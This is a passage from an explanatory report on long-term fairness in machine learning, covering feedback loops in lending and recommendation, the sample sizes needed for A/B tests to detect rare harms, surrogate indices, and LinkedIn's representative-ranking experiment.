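The lender sees repayments only for the people it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality among all applicants. This is clearest for equal opportunity. Among accepted people who repay, the share who were accepted is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. This check would show no gap for the hypothetical lender's new model, even though the model accepts 85% of creditworthy people in group X and 65% in group Y.

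The usual alternative is to predict which refused applicants would have repaid. For every 10,000 applicants, the new model refuses 1,120 people in group Y, of whom 420 would have repaid. If the lender's predictor estimates only 224, the lender will calculate that it accepts 780 of 1,004 creditworthy people in group Y, or 78%. If its estimate for group X is right, the gap will appear to be 7 points instead of 20. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm which optimises the measured gap could exploit this kind of error to reduce the measurement without improving anything for applicants.

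Their own algorithm limits the possible error in these predictions and encourages the lender to accept some people it would otherwise refuse, in order to learn about them. In partly simulated tests, it performed almost as well as a system given everyone's true outcome. Such exploration is expensive for a real lender, which would lose about $82,500 on average by lending to 100 people chosen at random from those refused in group Y. About 62 of them would default and damage their credit. Choosing applicants close to the cutoff would cost less, but the lender would learn little about the others.

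### Dissatisfied users who leave

People can also disappear from the data by choosing to stop using a product. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 900 users and 30% wrong for another 100, so the average error rate is 7.5%. If half of the second group leave, the average falls to 6.3%, even though the recogniser is no more accurate for anyone.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses what happens when users leave and a company retrains its model on those who remain. In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each. The company does not intend to favour either group, and its first model is fair, with similarly high accuracy for both. One group then loses a few users through random fluctuations, so the next model fits that group slightly worse than the other, and more of its members leave.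 After 500 rounds, almost none of that group remains.

In a simpler case, half the users want a setting of +1 and half want −1, and each user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from the setting the company chooses. In each round, a fraction e^(−dissatisfaction) of users stay, and equal numbers of new users of each type arrive. A setting of 0 treats everyone equally. But if 55% of users want +1, the setting that minimises average dissatisfaction is 0.1. About 44% of the +1 users then stay, compared with 30% of the others. After the new users arrive, the +1 share is about 55.5%, so the company moves the setting slightly further towards +1, and over repeated rounds it ends up serving one group.

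This would not happen if users were twice as sensitive to dissatisfaction, because so many of both types would leave each round that the equal numbers of newcomers would restore the balance. A real product may not attract equal numbers, because people who hear that it doesn't understand their accent may never try it. The direction of the loop therefore depends on arrivals as well as departures, and a company that tracks only the retention of existing users would miss the effect of arrivals.

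The reason users leave also differs between products. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) assumes that users of speaker verification stay if the system classifies them correctly, whereas loan applicants stay if they are approved. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues let simulated applicants drop out after repeated denials they see as unjust, and after watching what happens to their peers. Equal approval rates would equalise departures only if refusal itself drives people away.

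Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model for the worst plausible mix of users rather than the actual mix. In practice, this gives extra weight to examples with large errors. A company can use this method without demographic data, but it has to decide how small a group to protect. In a text autocomplete test with online crowdworkers, the method raised satisfaction among minority users. The guarantee is weaker if errors vary a lot within each group, since much of the extra weight then goes to examples that are hard for reasons other than group membership.

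### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call it performative prediction when acting on a prediction changes the outcomes it is meant to forecast. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with the formal theory. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention on the people it scores.

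Suppose the lender charges more to people it considers risky, and higher payments cause more defaults. In one group, 10% would default on the cheapest loan, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. The lender first predicts 10% and sees 15%. It retrains to predict 15% and sees 17.5%. With further retraining, both the prediction and the default rate approach 20%.

This end point is performatively stable, meaning that the model is accurate for the population it has created. Each retraining seems to correct an error in the previous model, and the final model passes any test of accuracy. But half of the defaults come from the lender's own pricing, and measuring accuracy on recent data can't reveal this. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to research that treats such effects as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium,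 and argues for continuous involvement by institutions instead. The example supports that objection somewhat, because the lender would stop looking for problems once it reached the equilibrium.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) uses the mathematics of dynamical systems to classify feedback loops by what they change. A loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes two of the types. In a sampling loop, people whom the system serves badly use it less, so the data represent them even less well. In an individual loop, the system changes the person, as when recommendations shift a user's opinions.

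Hashimoto and colleagues model a sampling loop, in which users leave and so drop out of the data, while Liu and colleagues model an individual loop, in which borrowers' credit scores change. A company that confuses the two may choose a remedy that doesn't work. For example, reweighting the data can compensate for missing users, but it doesn't help a borrower whose score has already fallen.

### Simulations over many rounds

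Most of these results come from models simple enough to solve on paper. When applicants come back repeatedly and their behaviour depends on earlier decisions, researchers usually have to run simulations. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) defines the goal of this work as achieving and maintaining fairness over time rather than in isolated decisions.

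D'Amour and colleagues (2020) argued for simulation using Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for simulating small societies in which an algorithm makes repeated decisions. In one example, which simulated lending to two groups from a fixed pool of applicants, a lender that followed equal opportunity at every step harmed the disadvantaged group's long-term outcomes, whereas one that maximised profit did not. A one-off fairness check would have ranked the two lenders in the wrong order.

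*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the source of that account of the lending result, reaches a partly different conclusion with its own simulator. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with initial wealth drawn from a standard income dataset in which men are richer. Borrowers who repay their loans become wealthier, richer groups apply more often, and approvals encourage further applications. Under these conditions, the profit-maximising lender also does badly on equality, ending with a wealth gap of 1,181 between men and women.

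A lender that tries to equalise acceptance among creditworthy applicants does little better, with a wealth gap of 1,087. It satisfies the rule early on, and the rule then stops affecting its decisions. The lender still treats applicants equally, but many women stop applying, and men end up filing four times as many applications. The share of women who receive a loan in a given period falls to 1.8%. When Palit and colleagues instead penalised the wealth gap itself, the gap fell to 47 and almost everyone received a loan at some point.

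They describe the cost as modest, but the lender kept only about two thirds of the maximum profit, and few product teams would get approval for a launch that lost that much. In the newer simulation, a default also leaves the borrower no poorer. This rules out the harm from over-lending that worried Liu and colleagues, so it isn't surprising that the simulation favours wider lending. Liu and colleagues, in turn, assumed that being refused a loan does no harm.

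### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

Fairness may not always cost a company money, which makes its neglect harder to explain by incentives alone. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness in recommender systems can improve overall performance if the company optimises it over time, for example because a better balance keeps creators and users on the platform. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out the conditions under which something similar holds in lending.

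In one model, a lender uses historical data to create a set of policies, each with a different weight on fairness between 0 and 1. Every policy in the set is efficient on the historical data, so the lender can become fairer only by losing money. The lender chooses one, and its decisions change the applicants' scores before the same people apply again. The question is whether a fairer policy from the same set could now be at least as good as the one it chose for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, and strictly better for one of them.

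A lender could earn more over two rounds by lending to some applicants just below its break-even point. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and an applicant has a 78% chance of repaying. Lending to her loses 0.1 on average. Suppose also that if she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 88%, so that loan earns 0.4 on average. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. The expected gain in the second round is 0.78 × 0.4, or about 0.31, which exceeds the initial loss. A bank that had refused her the first time would still estimate a 78% chance of repayment and refuse her again.

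Whether some positive weight on fairness beats a weight of zero depends on the kind of fairness and on how the lender counts its losses. Under what the paper calls Rawlsian fairness, the lender tries to improve the position of the worse-off group, and no group's acceptance rate falls. If the lender counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes, some positive weight will then beat zero as long as repayment raises people's scores. Under egalitarian fairness, the lender tries to shrink the gap between groups, which it can also do by refusing more people in the advantaged group. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then outweigh the profit the lender gives up on the advantaged group, and the policy must not overshoot and leave the advantaged group worse off.

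Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on American credit scores for white and Black consumers, with a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (the same ratio as the hypothetical lender's $1,500 and $300). Repayment raised a score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50. Under Rawlsian fairness, every weight below about 0.19 did worse than some higher weight. At 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same.

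The size of the reward for repayment affects how far the lender should go:

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight on fairness that beats all lower ones | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The result reversed under egalitarian fairness. The lender raised the cutoff for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, and its losses after deployment were lowest when it ignored fairness. Whether fairness reduced the lender's losses therefore depended on which definition it used. Under both definitions, the policies set separate cutoffs by race, which the law may not allow.

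The comparison also omits the cost of the first round of extra loans, because it counts the lender's results only after applicants return. This cost is tiny for people just below break-even, but a cutoff of 580 instead of 655 also includes people well below it. A two-week A/B test would instead measure some of the cost of the extra loans and none of the later benefit.

The paper's most useful warning is that a lender that judges its model by accuracy can score better by making loans that leave applicants less likely to repay. Under this measure, refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, as does accepting someone who defaults. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying. A lender that refuses them all makes 45 errors. A more generous lender accepts them all, and 55 default. Suppose that default cuts a person's chance of repaying to 20%, while repayment leaves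 it at 45%. When everyone reapplies, the generous lender refuses the 55 defaulters, of whom 11 would have repaid, and accepts the other 45, of whom about 25 default. It now makes about 36 errors, so its accuracy is 64%, compared with 55% for the lender that refuses everyone. But its applicants' average chance of repaying has fallen from 45% to 31%.

Valdrighi and colleagues found the same pattern in the credit data when they assumed that scores could only fall. As the weight on fairness rose, measured accuracy improved and acceptance rates became fairer, while Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that counted only the profits and losses on its loans saw no such improvement. The equal opportunity measure has a related flaw. If refusals damage people's finances badly enough, fewer refused applicants remain creditworthy, so the number of wrongful refusals falls. Measured accuracy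 and equal opportunity could therefore both improve while applicants become worse off.

### Applying the models to real companies

The credit data in these papers provide only limited field evidence. They contain scores and repayment rates, but not how a particular loan or refusal changed anyone's score. The researchers chose those effects themselves. Hardt and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Valdrighi and colleagues all used the same American credit scores from 2003, so agreement between their results is weaker support than agreement across three separate datasets would be.

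The predicted effect of a fairness constraint depends heavily on how a model assumes people respond to being accepted. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which acceptance may give people a "leg-up" that helps them qualify in future, or may reduce their motivation to qualify. Imposing fairness helps only if the leg-up effect is stronger, and the researchers found that the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. A company needs empirical evidence to determine which effect is stronger in its own setting.

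Company data often can't show how people would have responded to a different decision rule. Palit and colleagues point out that credit datasets, for example, usually record what happened under a single acceptance rule. Testing a rule that is expected to harm a protected group would be unethical and probably illegal. A simulation avoids this problem, but someone has to specify how the simulated people respond.

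The models are good evidence that harmful feedback loops can arise without prejudice or carelessness, and that a well-meant fairness rule can make things worse. They also show which quantities determine the outcome. They are very weak evidence about how many companies have such loops. Studies of deployed systems in fields such as hiring and health care are more informative on that question.

The hypothetical lender most needs to know what happens to the 180 creditworthy people whom only its new model refuses. It can't identify them, but it could ask a sample of refused applicants near the cutoff for permission to check their credit records a year later. If most had found a loan elsewhere at a similar price, the feedback loop would be weak, and the case for changing the model would rest on the immediate refusals. If their credit scores had fallen behind those of similar people just above the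 cutoff, the lender could estimate the delayed harm, though it would probably have launched several newer models by then.

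## Controlled experiments and what short tests can detect

Models of feedback loops depend on quantities that must be measured, such as how much a refusal lowers a person's credit score. Random assignment is the best way to measure them, but an A/B test can detect a harm only if it includes enough people and lasts long enough for the harm to appear.

### How many users a rare harm requires

To detect the doubling of the lender's bankruptcy error, from 1 to 2 applicants in 10,000, a one-sided test needs about 185,000 applicants per version. A two-sided test, which also checks for a fall, needs more. At the 5% significance level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real), the number per version is

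$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.0003}{0.0001^2} \approx 235{,}000,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. A harm that is a tenth as common takes about ten times as many users:

| Harm doubles from | Users per version if everyone is at risk | Users per version if only a known 2% are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 116,000 |
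| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 1.2 million |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 11.8 million |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 118 million |

Upstart's reported figures imply roughly 2.8 million rate inquiries in the second quarter of 2026. A lender of that size would need about two years of inquiries to get enough people for a test that requires 11.8 million in each of its two versions.

The last column assumes that the company knows which group is at risk and compares only its members. If the error doubles for 2% of users and nobody knows which 2%, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.02 in 10,000, and the test needs about 400 million users per version. If the company instead checks 50 groups at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by 50 controls the false alarms but more than doubles the sample that each group needs.

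With 50,000 applicants per version, the lender would have at best a one in four chance of detecting that the bankruptcy error had doubled in frequency. The error would have to become almost four times as common for the lender to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The lender could instead test the record-matching software directly. It could collect pairs of different people who share a surname and have similar birth dates, and count how often each version confuses them. About 1,100 pairs per version would be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. The test would show that the new software is worse, but not how many real applicants suffer from the error. This kind of test can only detect harms that someone has already thought of.

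### What a test without failures can rule out

If a test finds no harm in n independent cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If harm occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose the lender checks 10,000 decisions and finds no bankruptcy errors. The error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 600 errors a year for a lender with 2 million applicants. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, only about 200 of the 10,000 decisions concern its members, so the error rate for that group could be as high as 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 for the group, the lender would have to check 30,000 decisions about its members and find no errors, which would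 require a sample of about 1.5 million decisions in all.

The rule also assumes that the lender would notice every failure. An applicant who never learns that the software recorded a stranger's bankruptcy as hers has no reason to complain, so receiving no complaints is much weaker evidence than finding no errors in decisions that somebody has checked.

A test in which a language model gives no harmful answers can still help estimate the risk of harm in use. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't establish that the next will be safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend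 the trend to the number the model will receive in use.

If Q(n) is roughly the probability that the worst of n queries produces a harmful answer, researchers have found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose the probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the probability will be about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test that drew one answer from each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

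Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time across all their settings for this task, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

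The method fits its trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual queries can distort it. It also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues studied misuse and behaviour such as power-seeking, not unfair treatment. A lender could try a similar method if its matching software gives a probability for each match. But if the test data contain few names from the affected community, the trend will be wrong for the people at greatest risk.

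### Why random assignment can miss a feedback loop

Even a very large test can miss a feedback loop if both versions share training data. Suppose the lender assigns 10,000 applicants to each of its two models. In the example from the first section, the old model produces 1,100 loans to group Y and the new one produces 880. The lender trains its next model on all 1,980 loans and uses it for everybody. If having fewer examples makes that model less accurate for group Y, accuracy falls equally in both halves of the experiment, so the measured difference is zero.

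The lender could train each version only on the data that version generates. But Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that separating the data can make the experiment differ from the launched product. A version that serves 5% of users would learn from 5% of the data during the test and from all of it after launch. The paper is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

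A shared market causes a similar problem. If 2,000 people are competing for 200 jobs and a test gives half of them a new alert service, people with alerts might get 120 of the jobs and people without them 80. The service then appears to raise the chance of getting a job by 50%. But the test measured the advantage of having alerts when others don't, and that advantage disappears at launch, when everyone has alerts and there are still 200 jobs. Any group that is slower to respond to alerts may end up worse off than before.

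The company can avoid some of this by testing each version in whole regions that have their own markets and training data. An American lender would then have at most 50 states to compare instead of millions of applicants, and differences between state economies could easily hide the effect.

The other obstacle is that experiments are short. Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The lender's loop involves a refusal, a credit file that stays thin, a second application and a retrained model, and could easily take more than a year. Short tests also overrepresent very active users and leave out anyone who doesn't use the product during the test. If a speech recogniser has already driven away people with a certain accent, they won't be in the experiment that evaluates its successor.

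### Google's long-running advertising experiments

More than a decade ago, Google developed a way to measure "ads blindness", its researchers' term for how people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running an A/B test for longer didn't isolate this learning. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of this effect varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Even small variations can hide the slower change in users, and the researchers found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

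They solved the problem by comparing people who saw the same ads but had different histories. In the simpler design, one set of users sees the usual ads for several months while another sees the new version, and then both see identical pages. If users in the second set now click less often than those in the first, the cause must be what they learned earlier.

The first design gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google added a second. Every day it showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old one, and compared them with users who had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the new version that day, so the difference in their behaviour measured how much the second group had learned so far. For ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

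A company can easily make the wrong decision if it doesn't know how users' willingness to click will change over time. In a hypothetical case, extra ads raise clicks by 10% at first, but users then become 12% less willing to click, so total clicks end up about 3% lower (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97). Google found large long-term effects on phones.

Each study usually took about three months, so Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from measurements available in a short test. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence was the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Google added these predictions to the metric it used to judge experiments. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of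 ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The paper describes the effects on both users and the business as positive.

This is good evidence that a large company can consider effects beyond the current quarter and change its metric. However, ads blindness reduced clicks and therefore Google's revenue, so the case doesn't show that a company would make the same effort for a harm that falls on outsiders. The studies also measured learning across the whole population, so they wouldn't reveal a group that reacted differently. And because Google randomly assigned users, the experiments couldn't measure how advertisers responded.

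The lender could use the same principle at a much lower cost. Its experiment could last two weeks if it recorded which model each applicant got and checked on the applicants again a year later. It could run both models on every applicant and follow only those on whom the models disagree. Suppose that a refusal lowers a person's credit score by an average of 20 points after a year, and that scores have a standard deviation of 80 points. To detect the effect in group Y, the lender would need about 250 people per version from that group on whom the models disagree. If the new model approves nobody in group Y whom the old one would refuse, the models disagree on 11% of the group, so the experiment would need about 11,400 applicants per version.

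That is less than a quarter of the 50,000 in the lender's ordinary test. The lender would still need permission to check people's credit records, and someone would have to be willing to reopen a launch decision after a year. The comparison would be more reliable than one between applicants just above and just below a cutoff, because chance would determine who was refused. It would still miss any harm that comes from retraining a shared model.

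### Predicting long-term outcomes from early signs

Many companies won't wait a year, so they predict the long-term outcome from early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a formal method for doing this with two datasets. The experiment records which version people got (W) and their early outcomes (S), while older data record early outcomes and the long-term outcome (Y). Both datasets also contain characteristics that the product can't affect (X), such as age. The older data give a prediction rule,

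$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,],$$

which is called the surrogate index. The company calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages:

$$\text{long-term effect} = E[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 0\,].$$

For the lender, S might be whether a borrower misses a payment in the first three months, and Y whether the borrower defaults within three years. If borrowers who missed an early payment have historically been 50 percentage points more likely to default, a new loan that reduces early missed payments by 4 points is predicted to reduce defaults by 2 points.

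Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its results in the first six quarters, using data from three other sites to learn how early and later results were related. The predictions were close to the actual effects over nine years. The method also reduced the standard errors for the effect on employment by 35%, because it removes variation in later outcomes that the early ones don't explain. These results are encouraging, but they come from one programme. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies.

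The key assumption is surrogacy, which requires that the product affect the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes in S. A second assumption, comparability, requires that early and long-term outcomes have the same relationship in the old data as in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the two more generally as assuming that this relationship doesn't change between the versions and between the datasets, respectively. The two datasets alone can't test these assumptions, so testing them requires waiting for at least some long-term outcomes.

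Athey and colleagues give the example of using clicks on an ad as a surrogate for purchases. This works for informative ads, because people who click on them are more likely to buy. It fails for clickbait ads, which get clicks from people who have no interest in the item. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error.

Surrogacy can also fail for one group while it holds for everyone else. Suppose the lender tests a loan with low payments in the first year and higher ones later. Early missed payments fall from 10% to 6% in both groups. Most people in group X can afford the later payments, but many in group Y can't, and this adds 6 points to group Y's default rate:

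| | Share of borrowers | Predicted change in defaults | Actual change in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80% | −2 points | −2 points |
| Group Y | 20% | −2 points | +4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | −2 points | −0.8 points |

A lender that waited three years to validate its index would find that the index had correctly predicted a fall in defaults. The lender would discover the harm only by checking group Y separately. Comparability is also doubtful for group Y because of selective labels: the old data contain only borrowers whom earlier models accepted.

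Medical researchers have studied this problem more directly. *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners* (2025) calls it surrogate heterogeneity when a marker can replace the real outcome for some people but not for others. In the worst case, treatment moves the marker and the real outcome in opposite directions for some patients. When this happens, *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022) advises against using the marker for everyone.

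*Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (Knowlton and Parast, 2025) proposes using the marker only for patients for whom an earlier trial showed it to be reliable, and measuring the real outcome for the rest. The lender could similarly rely on early payments for group X and wait for actual defaults in group Y. But the test's statistical guarantees assume that the treatment does no harm on average to either set of patients, which a lender looking for harm can't assume. The lender would also need an earlier study with enough people from group Y to show where the marker fails.

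### How often short tests give the wrong answer

The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also found it hard to improve on a simple surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term metric.

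Known reversals tend to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from users. In a Facebook experiment, the ranking system gave some users weaker protection against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than the others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, points out that poor search results can make people search more at first, because they don't find what they want, and later drive them away.

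An effect can also grow or shrink a lot without reversing. When Pandora, a music service, changed its number of ads, the effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. A badge that Pinterest added raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Such shifts matter for fairness because a company may accept a small disadvantage to one group but not one twice as large.

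Published cases aren't a reliable guide to how often any of this happens. The experts thought reversals were overrepresented because they make interesting papers. Companies also usually stop an experiment early if the result is clearly bad, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence on long-term effects is scarce.

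These comparisons also use the company's own success as the long-term outcome, so the 95% agreement at Netflix doesn't show how often launches were bad for a particular group. Much of the work on better proxies has the same limit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for example, addresses hidden factors that distort the relationship between early and late outcomes. Free time is one such factor, because it can make people both more active now and more likely to stay. Removing that distortion would give the company a better estimate of retention, but the estimate would still be an average across users.

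*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) examines segments of users in 80 simulated A/B tests on two public datasets. The effect on the proxy metric within a segment had the opposite sign from the overall long-term effect 13% of the time in the advertising data and 68% of the time in the video recommendation data. Even so, decisions based on the best proxies agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome in 98.4% of tests, on average across the two datasets.

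Both figures are less informative than they seem. The long-term outcome favoured launching in 79 of the 80 tests, so a company that launched everything would have had the same 98.4% agreement. The segments in the video data are levels of user activity, not demographic groups. Amudala compares each segment with the long-term effect on everyone, not on that segment, so a proxy that correctly detected harm to one segment would count as wrong. The video dataset has only 7,176 users, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, a company could run a similar check on its own past experiments, using groups it has reason to worry about and those groups' actual long-term outcomes.

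### LinkedIn's test of representative ranking

LinkedIn has published one of the clearest experiments on a fairness change in a working product, its Recruiter service, which ranks job candidates for employers. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that reorders the results after the model has scored them. If women are 40% of the people who meet a search's criteria, at least 4 of the first 10 results must be women, at least 10 of the first 25, and so on down the list. If a gender would otherwise fall below its minimum at the next place, the system fills that place with the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't exceeded its share.

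For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave this ranking to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. A shortfall at a single position makes a whole search count as unrepresentative, so the 33% may make the old ranking look worse than it was. Another measure divides the least represented gender's share of the top 100 by its share of qualified candidates. On average, this ratio rose from about 77% to 99%.

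The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide. In this case, a large improvement in a fairness measure did little or no short-term harm to the business, so a team under pressure from product metrics would have had little reason to resist it.

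The test provides less evidence about how the new ranking affected candidates. Geyik and colleagues don't report whether women received more messages, interviews or jobs. LinkedIn randomly assigned recruiters rather than candidates, so the same woman could appear in both versions of the ranking, and the experiment couldn't compare candidates who had the new ranking with those who didn't. The rule also takes the search criteria as given. If an employer searches for an unbroken work history, the new ranking will accurately represent a pool that excludes many mothers.

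A year later, LinkedIn's Saint-Jacques and colleagues used a different method, which measures inequality without dividing people into groups. They compared the two versions of a product by the Atkinson index, which economists use to study incomes. One version of the index is

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{x}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{x_i}\right)^2,$$

where xᵢ is the number of visits by person i and x̄ is the average. In the earlier example of a website whose total visits double, A is 0 if all ten users now visit twice a day, but 0.26 if four of them visit 4.4 times and the other six 0.4 times. A value of 0.26 means that an equal distribution with 26% fewer visits would count as just as good. The company can calculate the index for each half of an A/B test and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

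The index can reveal a problem in a group that nobody thought to check, and it requires no data on race or gender. However, it doesn't show who was made worse off. A rare harm would barely affect it, and it would miss a change that made one group worse off and another better off by the same amount if the overall spread stayed the same.

LinkedIn employees wrote all of these studies. A company that found a large conflict between fairness and revenue would have much less reason to publish it, especially if it chose revenue, so the published tests can't show how often companies can improve fairness without losing much revenue.

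### Experiments on engineers and managers

The experiments above assign users to versions of a product. A few other experiments test how the people who build or buy AI systems respond to data, incentives and information.

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's mathematics scores from information on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course in machine learning, and the rest were freelancers. One group received data with a realistic flaw: some kinds of people were missing from the sample. Another received data without the flaw. Two more groups received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a plain-language guide to correcting the problem. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied the financial or other rewards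 for good performance. They then tested the engineers' algorithms on 20,000 new people whose scores they knew.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more strongly to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. There was no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code, although averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy because their errors were less alike.

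These results count against the idea that a company can fix unfair models mainly by reminding engineers to care. They also fit the version of the multitask model in which two kinds of work make each other easier, since good data made extra effort more worthwhile. But the experiment doesn't test whether a product metric crowds out fairness work. The engineers had only one task, and a group missing from the data still counted in the final test. At the lender, people missing from the data are usually missing from the metric too, so a stronger incentive could have a very different effect.

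Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers. They randomly assigned the managers to read about different proposed AI regulations, then asked about their views and plans. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and were less willing to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy, which included ethical issues, and less on training employees to use AI or buying AI software.

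The result suggests that managers' priorities can change when they expect outside pressure, which is some evidence against the view that they don't care. It is weak evidence about what they would do, because Cuéllar and colleagues measured intentions right after people had read about regulation, and a manager can easily say in a survey that discrimination matters. A budget for strategy might also pay for little more than documents.

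The most direct test of whether short-term metrics cause neglect would randomly assign product targets to teams and then follow what happens to users. Neither experiment does this. A large company could run such a test by choosing half of its product teams at random, judging them partly on a fairness outcome for a year, and having an outside group measure the results for all teams. Sample size would again be a limit. With 20 teams in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change in targets.

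## Deployed systems seen through audits, court records and company reports

Most of what outsiders know about neglected harms in deployed systems comes from audits, lawsuits and companies' published accounts of their own mistakes, since companies rarely run experiments on their own target metrics.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

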